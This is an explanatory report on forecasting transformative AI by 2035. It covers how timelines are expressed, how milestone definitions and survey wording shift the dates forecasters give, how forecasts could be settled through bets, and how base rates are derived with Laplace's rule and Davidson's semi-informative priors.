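# Forecasting transformative AI by 2035, and why observers disagree about short timelines

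## What it means to forecast transformative AI by 2035

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows when or whether it will arrive. People who have studied the question closely give dates decades apart, and some think it is quite likely to arrive by about 2035.

Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI" at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. The term classifies AI by its consequences, so a system counts if it sets off a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, whether or not it has anything like a human mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is instead defined by ability, as AI that matches or beats skilled people across most non-physical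 work. Karnofsky expected that AGI would probably be transformative, but thought AI could also be transformative while falling well short of AGI. A system that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments to test them might speed up technological progress enormously and still be poor at most other jobs.

A forecast of when AI will reach such a milestone is called a timeline. A timeline is properly a probability for each year, but people usually quote it as a single date, which causes a good deal of confusion.

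### One curve, several dates

A forecaster can express a timeline by spreading 100 percentage points over the coming years, with more points on the years in which transformative AI seems more likely to arrive. The share for year *t* is *p(t)*, and the year with the largest share is the modal year. The sum of the shares from now to the end of year *T* is the cumulative probability *F(T)*, the chance that transformative AI will have arrived by then. The median is the first year in which *F* reaches 50%, and "the chance by 2035" is *F(2035)*.

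A real forecast shows how far apart these can be. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord discusses the forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a leading proponent of short timelines, held earlier in 2026 for AI that equals the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Ord divided Kokotajlo's probability among US presidential terms, and the last column gives the running total.

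| Presidential term | Chance of arrival in that term | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| Next, to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| The one after, to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| All later terms | 24% | |

Kokotajlo's curve peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by that point. His median was 2030. Interpolating roughly between the table's figures of 63% by the start of 2033 and 76% by the start of 2037 gives a little over 70% by the end of 2035. He also put a 10% chance on dates beyond 2050. So "2028", "2030", "about 70% by 2035" and "there is a real chance that it takes more than 25 years" are all fair reports of the same belief.

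The mode comes before the median because the probability curve is lopsided. The event cannot happen earlier than now but could be delayed almost indefinitely, so the probability is concentrated in the near years and then declines slowly. As a result, Kokotajlo's most likely single year fell in the current presidential term, even though the most likely term was the next one.

Readers mix these numbers up. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of the coming years, and it predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the next decade than the industrial revolution had. Many people took the title as a prediction that the decisive events would happen in 2027. Seven months later the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. Alexander had tried to prevent this misreading at the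 launch by giving *Introducing AI 2027* the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Ord still expects some people to treat the forecast as discredited if 2027 passes without those events.

Ord also suspects that some people who disagree about timelines have similar probability distributions but emphasize different parts of them. One person stresses that the world could change within a few years, because that would matter enormously, while another stresses that 10 to 20 years is likelier than two or three. Both statements are true of Ord's own distribution, which has a median of 2038 and an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. Ord gives about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, so the chance by 2035 must be between 20% and 50%. Since a forecaster whose median falls after 2035 can still give a substantial chance of transformative AI by then, it is worth asking every forecaster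 for both figures.

### Where the mid-2030s date comes from

The choice of 2035 goes back to Karnofsky's May 2016 essay rather than to any feature of the technology. The essay put the chance of transformative AI within the next 20 years at 10% or more. That period ends in 2036, and 2035 is the nearest round number. The 20-year horizon suited a funder deciding what to work on. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy would probably have worked on the risks of advanced AI even without the 10% estimate, but that the estimate was important to ranking them as highly as it did.

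It was a cautious claim, and Karnofsky made a safer one too: he was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. Surveys of AI researchers also supported the claim, but he gave them little weight because he thought the respondents were mostly answering off the cuff. He relied more on long, undocumented conversations with a few technical advisers. The three he had talked to most were junior researchers and friends of his, including Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky conceded that outsiders would find the claim very hard to check.

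Five years on, Open Philanthropy had commissioned a stack of technical reports, and Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines* (2021), gave a fuller forecast:

- more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036
- about a 50% chance by 2060
- about a two-thirds chance by 2100.

The end date had not changed while the time left had shrunk from 20 years to 15, so an unchanged 10% was already a slightly bolder claim. Even so, most of the probability lay later. The forecast assigns a little over 10 percentage points to the first 15 years, nearly 40 to the next 24, and only about 17 to the 40 years after that. The remaining third is for the next century or never. In 2021, then, one of the people taking the idea most seriously saw 2036 as the early end of the plausible range.

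Karnofsky now used "transformative AI" to mean AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He mainly had one route to it in mind, which he called PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement": AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. The reasoning is that people had to come up with the new technologies and ideas that drove the earlier revolutions. Trained researchers are scarce and take a long time to produce, whereas a company can copy a capable AI system as often as its computers allow. If such systems could carry a research project from the first question to the working result, even without being good at driving trucks or teaching children, the supply of researchers would stop being the main limit on progress, including progress in AI itself.

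Karnofsky's 10% figure was a considered judgment rather than a measurement, though that doesn't make it wrong. The separate lines of evidence he pooled gave probabilities from 8% to about 20% by 2036. The lowest came from a calculation based almost entirely on how long and how hard people had tried to build such AI, and the highest came from a survey of AI researchers. Karnofsky also acknowledged that no robust expert consensus supported the claim, because no field of experts was devoted to the question.

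### How "short" came to mean something else

In 2016, the claim that transformative AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 needed a long defense. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, points out that Karnofsky spent some 8,500 words on it. In *"Long" Timelines to Advanced AI Have Gotten Crazy Short*, Toner (2025) recalls how people argued about timelines before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. People with "short timelines" held that extremely advanced AI might arrive within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years. People with "long timelines" answered that there was no evidence it would arrive any time soon, say within 30 years.

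By the spring of 2025, "short" and "long" timelines referred to shorter periods than they once had. Amodei had written that January that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Many of those still known for long timelines were talking about human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which used to count as short. On the forecasting site Metaculus, users' average estimate of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 in just five years, according to figures that Ord cites.

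The shift also changes what the labels imply in practice. In the old argument, people who thought advanced AI might be 15 years off wanted to start safety research and international agreements at once, because these could take decades. Those who thought it was too distant to foresee wanted to focus on present-day problems such as bias and surveillance. A sceptic who now says 2040 still has a "long" timeline, but it no longer supports the old sceptical conclusion, because 2040 is well inside the period for which the early worriers wanted to prepare.

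*A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* tracks the dates given by individual forecasters, which moved earlier in 2023 and 2024 and mostly later during 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. Calling a timeline "short" relative to what other people expect this year is therefore not much use for judging a forecast. It is better to tie the label to a fixed date and call a timeline short if it gives a substantial probability to transformative AI by 2035. By that definition, Ord has a short timeline and Karnofsky's 2021 forecast was a borderline case.

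### The spread in late 2026, and three reasons for it

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, is at the early end of the range. On November 10, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. Eight days later, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of that at somewhat under 50%. His *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert, polled in April and May, gave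 2050 for AGI if it arrives this century, and a one in five chance that it doesn't.

There are three possible explanations, and more than one may be true. The simplest is that these people are forecasting different events. Mowshowitz lists half a dozen things that "timelines" can refer to, among them the first system with some particular ability, the first large effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer make a difference. These could happen years apart. An AI that takes over the research at one company is a much narrower development than one that outperforms nearly all professionals at an affordable price, which is roughly what the panel was asked to forecast. But different definitions cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Lifland and colleagues also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.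 That event is close to the panel's, and the date is more than 20 years before the panel's median.

Observers may also read the same evidence differently. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), who leans towards scepticism, argues that the better sceptics now agree with the enthusiasts about where AI is heading but disagree about speed and scale. They dispute whether AI will improve itself as fast as the enthusiasts expect, how uneven its abilities will be, and how long the rest of the world will take to change. The two sides disagree partly because they start from different assumptions. Williams begins from the rule that extraordinary things rarely happen, so he wants a great deal of evidence before believing in the fastest transformation in history, while someone who begins from the recent pace of progress needs much less. Even people who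 agree on the direction can react differently to the same report. When the independent evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, the AI Futures forecasters moved their dates much earlier. Mowshowitz thought that anyone who had listened to the companies should have made much of that change months before.

The remaining explanation is the observer's own position, including profession and age. Commenting on a copy of Toner's essay on a discussion forum, one reader described someone asking a room full of computational physicists in 2025 whether AI could soon do their jobs. They laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". The reader suggested that perhaps the physicists did not know the latest AI, or perhaps AI enthusiasts did not know physics and underrated the work still to do. Working closely with AI does not remove the problem either;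 Karnofsky compared relying only on AI researchers for such dates with asking oil companies to forecast climate change. Age may also matter. "In our lifetimes" covers perhaps 60 more years for a student and 15 for a professor near retirement, and the two have lived through different amounts of technological change, which may affect what each regards as normal.

To test these explanations, this report first defines the event and finds a base rate for it. It then extrapolates trends in computing power and measured ability, allowing for AI that speeds up its own development and for whatever might hold it back. Finally, it examines the record of earlier forecasts and how age and experience influence forecasters, then weighs the surviving estimates against one another.

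## Define the event and how it will be judged

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Neither gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, and researchers have never agreed on one. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes one researcher who dates AGI to the first large language models and another who thinks it has yet to arrive, because today's systems need far more data than a person does. Whether "AGI by 2035" is already true or quite doubtful therefore depends on the definition. The investor Nathan Benaich grades the predictions in the annual *State of AI Report* a year after making them, but the October 2026 edition predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it, and Lee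 (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could grade that prediction.

### From automated coding to a transformed economy

Other forecasters have replaced AGI with narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses successive milestones in coding, AI research and expert work in general. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which included questions about machines that outperform people at all work, including physical work. In autumn 2023, 2,778 published AI researchers answered the survey. The table lists these definitions in rough order of difficulty, ending with transformative AI.

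| Milestone | Definition | Why it could exist in 2035 without the next |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | AI that can "fully automate an AGI project's coding work" | It may choose experiments badly |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI that can "fully automate AI R&D, making all human researchers obsolete" | It may be weak in law, medicine or management |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks" | It may have no robots good enough for physical work |
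| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | "Unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | On the plain meaning of the words, it could not |
| Full automation of labour | For any occupation, machines "could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply than people | Employers may not have built or bought the machines |
| Transformed economy | AI has changed the world about as much as the industrial revolution did | |

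The AI Futures Project defines each of its milestones in a way that someone could in principle measure. An Automated Coder, running on 5% of a company's computing power, would get as much coding done as all the company's human coders would without AI. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says more plainly that the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's headline milestone used to be a harder one, the superhuman coder, which AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* required to work 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Anyone who compares the group's dates from before and after the switch may mistake the effect of the new milestone for a change in the group's views.

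A company could have automated coders for some time before it had automated researchers. Faster coding lets a team try more ideas until it runs short of computing power for experiments. After that, progress depends on what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them. To count as a Superhuman AI Researcher, a system using 1% of the company's computing power has to match a team in which every member has the taste of the company's best researcher. Lifland and colleagues expect this milestone in 2027 and describe it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

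The measurable version of TED-AI is a system that could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It must be able to do any tenth of those jobs on half of the country's AI computing power, but it need not do the full 95% at once. AI Futures Project says its model converts skill at AI research into general skill only "very roughly", so its TED-AI dates deserve less trust than its dates for automated coding.

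The panel that gave 2050 for AGI had a similar event in mind, with different conditions. This is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters (people with a top record in forecasting tournaments) and the US public. The Forecasting Research Institute told its members to count a system as AGI only if it

- is commercially available
- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job
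- costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

LEAP's definition of AGI requires less skill than TED-AI, which has to match the top experts, but it requires wider coverage and the system has to be for sale. A TED-AI that a company kept for its own research would not count as AGI under LEAP's definition.

Unlike both of these, HLMI includes physical work. In 2023, ESPAI respondents estimated that AI able to install the wiring in a new house was 17 years away, or about 2040. A forecaster could accept that date, expect TED-AI in 2030, and give HLMI little chance by 2035 without contradiction.

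The order in the table is not a strict one, though. Karnofsky's automated science could transform the economy while people still did the plumbing.

### Every task, or every occupation

The questions about HLMI and full automation of labour differ by a few words, and that difference moved the date for a 50% chance by 69 years. The 1,714 researchers who answered the question about tasks (HLMI) gave a combined 50% chance by 2047. The 774 who answered the question about occupations (full automation of labour) gave a 50% chance by 2116. The tasks group gave a 10% chance by 2027, so its chance for 2035 lies between 10% and 50%, or about a quarter by linear interpolation between the two dates. The occupations group did not reach 10% until 2037, so its chance for 2035 is below 10%.

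An occupation is presumably a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI), they can do every occupation too. Full automation of labour should therefore come no later than HLMI. Yet respondents to the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys put it more than 60 years later. The organisers put the two questions to different people, so no individual had to hold both views. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that they assigned alternative phrasings at random, so the gap probably comes from the questions rather than from who answered them.

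Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the 69-year gap, but they suggest several explanations. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the occupations group may have allowed for disasters, although they would have had to expect very severe ones to add 69 years. That group also had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not.

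People may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". The jobs they expected to be automated last are some evidence against this, since the most common category was computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. Finally, some may have taken automation to mean that employers had actually replaced their staff, even though the instructions were to "think feasibility, not adoption". I don't favour any single cause. Many respondents probably had no settled date in mind and worked one out from what the question described.

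The forecast also depends on whether respondents supply probabilities or years. The organisers gave half the respondents a set of future years and asked for the probability of arrival by each. They gave the other half the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and asked for the years. For HLMI, people who supplied probabilities reached 50% after 34 years (2057), and people who supplied years reached it after 17 (2040). To produce the published 2047, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, giving both forms equal weight because they did not know which was more accurate.

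People give later forecasts when asked questions like "What is the chance by 2035?" than when asked questions like "When do you expect it?" Two surveys could produce different forecasts for 2035 for this reason alone.

### Able, affordable and in use

An AI system may be able to do a job years before it is cheap enough to use, and employers may take years more to adopt it. The milestones refer to different points in this sequence. For individual tasks, the ESPAI counted AI as ready if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system within a year, whether or not it chose to. LEAP's definition of AGI also requires the system to cost no more than five times as much as a human, and HLMI must cost less than a human.

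Suppose the first AI to match a good tax lawyer arrives in 2031, costs 40 times as much as the lawyer for the same work, and halves in price every year. It would reach LEAP's price limit in 2034 and become cheaper than the lawyer in 2037. A bet on "AI that can do a tax lawyer's job by 2035" would win if the AI only had to match the lawyer's work or also meet LEAP's price limit, but would lose if it had to be cheaper than the lawyer.

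Computing capacity also matters, because even a brilliant AI system cannot transform an economy if there are only enough computers to run a few copies. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines a description of "powerful AI" that therefore includes enough computing power to run millions of copies.

Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI depends on AI being used, and firms, regulators and customers take time to adjust. LEAP measures use with the Technological Richter Scale, on which the statistician Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The industrial revolution belongs at about level 9. In April and May 2026 the experts gave, on average, a 24% chance that AI would be at level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance that it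 would be at level 10, for a total of 35% for something like transformative AI. The median expert gave only a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, even assuming that it comes this century. The comparison is loose because it sets an average against a median, but it suggests that some of the experts expect AI to transform society without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI.

A forecast may also assume conditions that differ from those in the real world. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had not been clear about whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and that some of its forecasters had assumed no slowdown. Its dates now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A prediction of what will actually happen has to account for a possible slowdown. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might put the chance of transformative AI by 2035 at 80%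 at full speed and 40% with a deliberate slowdown. If they give the slowdown a 30% chance, their overall probability should be 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40%, or 68%.

### Who decides that it has happened

Even a precisely defined event can be hard to observe. One reader of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) asked how the forecasters would know that an Automated Coder existed, since there might never be a clear moment at which a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI. No company is likely to test this by giving up either one. The AI Futures Project relies on indirect signs: the length of task that AI can complete, how much it speeds up programmers, and the leading company's revenue. Kokotajlo guesses that an Automated Coder corresponds to programmers working 20 times faster, while the group's full model gives 32 times in its median case. A judge could look up revenue in published accounts,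 but would still need a guess at how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring in.

Results on standard tests depend on how the testers run them, although such tests look more objective. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' usual software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. A bet on a 90% score would need to specify the software. The organisers also warn that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage use ten very different tasks instead of a single test, and treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

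OpenAI and Microsoft needed a workable definition of AGI because their partnership gave Microsoft commercial rights to OpenAI's technology only until AGI was reached. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows their attempts to define it. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is too vague for a contract. According to press reports, a 2023 agreement instead used the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026 they turned to fixed dates instead, and OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

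LEAP also relies on a panel, and counts AGI as existing when more than half the panellists agree that it does. This eventually gives every forecast a definite answer, so the institute can score its forecasters. But it also makes panellists predict one another's opinions, which caused trouble in LEAP's first survey, in 2025.

That survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prizewinning novels, outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cancer cures on its own. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as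 a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Readers on a discussion forum objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a panellist expects 90% of colleagues to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it if it isn't. If that panellist believes rapid progress has a 23% chance, they should expect an average vote of 36% (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%). An answer of 23% would imply a belief of only about 4%. The critics also pointed out that calling a scenario the "best match" is a weaker claim than saying it will come true, and that the slow scenario already contained a good deal of progress, with no option for less. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" also covered slower and faster worlds, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

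The institute accepted the point about probabilities and by early December 2025 had corrected the report, which now gives 23% as the expected share of panellists. It defended the design because a vote, unlike a private opinion about "rapid progress", can be scored, and noted that the report's main findings also rested on other questions. But we still can't tell from the corrected report what the experts believed. At least one panellist admitted answering as if the question were about a plain probability, and nobody knows how many others did, so the 23% is best left out of any estimate for 2035.

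### A bet on 2035

Suppose Ana gives transformative AI by 2035 a 40% chance and Ben gives it 5%. They could bet on this question:

> Will real gross world product in any calendar year from 2027 to 2035 be at least 10% higher than in every earlier year, according to World Bank figures published by the end of 2037?

World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. At 10% it would double in a little over seven. Comparing each year's output with the highest earlier level avoids counting recoveries as new growth. If a war cut output from 100 to 95 and it then rebounded to 106, growth for the year would be almost 12%, but output would be only 6% above its old peak. The extra two years give statisticians time to finish measuring output. The question does not mention AI because Ana and Ben might never agree on what caused the growth, and it is hard to think of anything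 other than AI that would make output grow so fast.

Ana may object that AI could be capable of all this in 2034 but not affect the growth figures until 2037. Ben may object that one exceptional year is not an industrial revolution. Both are right, and a second bet would address Ana's objection. It could use LEAP's definition of AGI, with a blind trial in place of the panel's vote. A referee draws 50 mainly non-physical occupations at random and gives the same tasks to the AI and to professionals at the 90th percentile. Other professionals judge the results without knowing whose they are. The AI has to win on 90% of the tasks in every occupation drawn, within the price limit. Passing all 50 would not quite prove that the AI could pass in every occupation, because an AI that failed in 6% of all occupations would still have about a 5% chance of passing (0.94^50 ≈ 0.05). Ana and Ben would have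 to accept that margin in advance. If Ana then won the bet on ability but lost the one on growth, they would know that she had been wrong about the speed of adoption.

Ana and Ben both expect to gain from the growth bet at any odds that imply a chance between 5% and 40%. At 20%, Ana risks $200 to win $800. She expects to gain $200 on average (0.4 × $800 − 0.6 × $200), and Ben expects to gain $150 (0.95 × $200 − 0.05 × $800).

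If Ana wins, the world may have changed so much that $800 means little to her, or Ben may not be around to pay it. So Ben should pay her the $800 now. If the growth has not come by the deadline, she returns $1,000 plus interest; otherwise she keeps the money. Ben's remaining risk is that Ana may not have $1,000 when the figures come out.

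## Start from a base rate

One way to arrive at a probability like Ana's 40% or Ben's 5% is to start by ignoring everything known about current AI and asking how often similar things happen. This frequency is the base rate, which the forecaster then raises or lowers as particular evidence comes in. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky gives the example of a founder who says that a startup will be the next Google. The founder may have good arguments, but most startups end up nothing like Google, including many whose founders were just as sure. A forecaster who starts with the founder's arguments can easily forget those failures.

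AGI has no such record, because nobody has built it. Dividing successes by years of trying gives a rate of zero, but the same calculation would have given zero for every invention the year before it appeared.

### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace dealt with this difficulty in a puzzle about the sunrise. Suppose you know only that the sun has risen on each of the past three days. Counting gives a 100% chance that it will rise tomorrow, which is too confident after so few days. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed that every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely. The result is the same as if you had seen one success and one failure before you began to count.

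For AI, each year is a trial and AGI is the success. After *n* years of failure there is one imaginary success among *n* + 2 real and imaginary observations, so the chance of success next year is 1/(*n* + 2). The chance of another failure is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), then (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) the year after, and so on. The product of these fractions over the next *m* years simplifies to (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), so the chance of at least one success is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

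The period from 2027 to 2035 covers nine years. Historians usually date the field of AI from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which gives 70 years of failure and a chance of 9/80, or about 11%. If the serious attempt began only in 2012, when deep learning (training many-layered networks on large amounts of data) took off, there have been 14 years of failure and the chance is 9/24, or about 38%.

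Both figures are probably too high, because the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, before there have been any failures. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that people at the Dartmouth workshop would have had to be 91% confident of AGI within ten years. By the same calculation, anyone counting from 2012 should have been 91% confident of AGI by the end of 2022.

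The length of a trial is also arbitrary. The chance of success in the first ten years rises from 91% to 99% if each trial lasts one month, and falls to 83% if each lasts two years. This choice matters much less after 70 years, when monthly trials still give about 11% for 2027 to 2035. The 50% starting chance is a more lasting problem, because it makes the record of failure the only reason for doubt. Anyone could have guessed in 1956 that such an ambitious project would take a while.

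### A lower first-year chance

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) replaced the 50% with something more believable. He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received one message a year, stating how much effort has gone into AI and whether anyone has built AGI. A prior is a probability held before looking at some body of evidence. Davidson's is "semi-informative" because it uses common knowledge about research projects but nothing about how AI works or what it can do.

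Suppose the chance of success in the first year is 1/*N*. Laplace's rule starts with two imaginary observations, one of them a success, and this version starts with *N*, also with one success. Each year of failure adds one observation, so after *n* failures the chance for the next year is 1/(*N* + *n*).

Davidson's preferred value is 1 in 300. After 70 failures, the chance for 2027 is 1/370. If 2027 fails, the chance for 2028 is 1/371, and so on to 1/378 for 2035. The chance that all nine years fail is

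369/370 × 370/371 × … × 377/378 = 369/378 ≈ 97.6%

and the chance of success is 9/378, or about 2.4%. The general formula is *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1), which turns back into Laplace's when *N* is 2.

Seventy years of failure have only lowered the yearly chance of AGI from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Those failures should hardly move someone who expected the work to take centuries. The argument that success can't be near because researchers have been trying for decades is a good reply to someone who expected AGI by 1970. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must do so mainly because they believe AGI was always going to be very hard.

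How far each failure should lower the estimate is a matter of judgment, and Davidson adjusts it through the number of imaginary successes. If the yearly chance starts at 1 in 100, a century of failure lowers it to 1 in 200 with one imaginary success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten. He thought values between 0.5 and 1 gave sensible results.

### What to compare AGI with

The 1 in 300 comes from a reference class, a group of events the forecaster treats as similar to the one in question. Davidson relied most on ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 that succeeded, with a median time of 75 years. Because this list leaves out projects that never worked, his conservative estimate gave AGI only a 25% chance in its first century, which is what 1 in 300 implies.

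Davidson used other comparisons mainly to set upper limits. If every field now attempting a transformative technology had a first-year chance of success above 1 in 100, we should expect more such inventions than he found believable. History contains perhaps two events on the scale of AGI, which suggested a limit of 1 in 130. The best data are on well-known mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved each year, but he trusted this comparison least because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

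The table applies each of these figures to the years 2027 to 2035.

| Basis for the first-year chance | First-year chance | AGI in 2027–2035, counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1 in 2 | 11% | 38% |
| Goals of serious research fields, optimistic | 1 in 50 | 7% | 13% |
| Technologies that fields are now attempting | at most 1 in 100 | at most 5% | at most 7% |
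| Past transformations of work and society | at most 1 in 130 | at most 4% | at most 6% |
| Mathematical conjectures | 1 in 170 | 4% | 5% |
| Goals of serious research fields, conservative | 1 in 300 | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| Goals of serious research fields, lower limit | 1 in 3,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The choice of comparison changes the estimate almost fortyfold, even when everyone counts from 1956. A later starting date matters a great deal under Laplace's rule but very little at 1 in 300, where the failures it removes had hardly lowered the estimate. Starting in 2012 is also somewhat circular, because a forecaster picks that year for what deep learning has done since, and a base rate is supposed to leave that evidence out.

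A sceptic could start the count of failed years in 5000 BC, arguing that people have been trying to automate their work since then. Technology hardly changed in most of those years, so Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technical progress. All the time before 1956 then came to between 139 and 220 modern years, and the 1-in-300 estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 fell only from about 4% to about 3%. Counting every year equally would add almost 7,000 years of failure and lower the chance to about 0.2%.

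Counting people instead of years gives a much earlier date. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post of Davidson's introduction, argued that most people who wonder when AGI will come must live shortly before it arrives, because their number keeps growing. If that number grows exponentially, half of them live within one doubling time of AGI's arrival. But people could have made the same argument during any earlier burst of interest in AI, and they would have been wrong.

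The method is also too coarse to distinguish between the milestones in the previous section. Someone forecasting when AI will match experts at desk work would look at much the same comparisons as someone forecasting when machines will be able to do every job, and both might well choose 1 in 300.

### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which 100,000 people work on AI should count for more than a year in which 100 do, so Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years devoted to AI so far. He used a percentage because discoveries tend to need more work as a field matures. Under this definition, going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 counts the same as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

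He set the chance per trial so that the answer for a field growing at the usual speed would stay the same. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, while AI, judging by its published papers, grew by about 11%. At those rates, one year of AI research contains as many trials as about two and a half ordinary years. The 70 past years then count as 174 and the next nine as 22, so the chance for 2027 to 2035 is 22/(300 + 174 + 22 − 1), or just over 4%. That is nearly double the calendar-year figure, even though the past failures also count for more.

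Davidson's other measure was the computing power used to develop the largest AI system, again in steps of 1%. To assign a probability to each step, he had to estimate how much growth in computing power was equivalent to a given growth in research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given score on an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total research effort had roughly doubled in that time, so Davidson treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing power. He also tried estimates based on the computation done by a human brain over 30 years and by the whole of evolution, but admitted that these strayed from the spirit of the exercise.

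His results for AGI by 2036, as seen from 2021, were:

- 4% counting calendar years, with a range of 1.5% to 9%
- 8% counting research effort, with a range of 2% to 15%
- 15% counting computing power, with a range of 2% to 25%.

To combine them, he gave each measure an initial weight of 30% and put the last 10% on AGI being impossible. He then took weight away from the versions that gave AGI the highest chance of arriving before 2020. For example, someone who starts out equally confident in first-year chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 should be only about 7% confident in the 1 in 10 by 2020. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

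The 8% is now out of date. Davidson calculated that it would fall to 4.6% if 2025 passed without AGI. Most of that drop comes from having 11 years left instead of 16, and the rest from the additional years without AGI.

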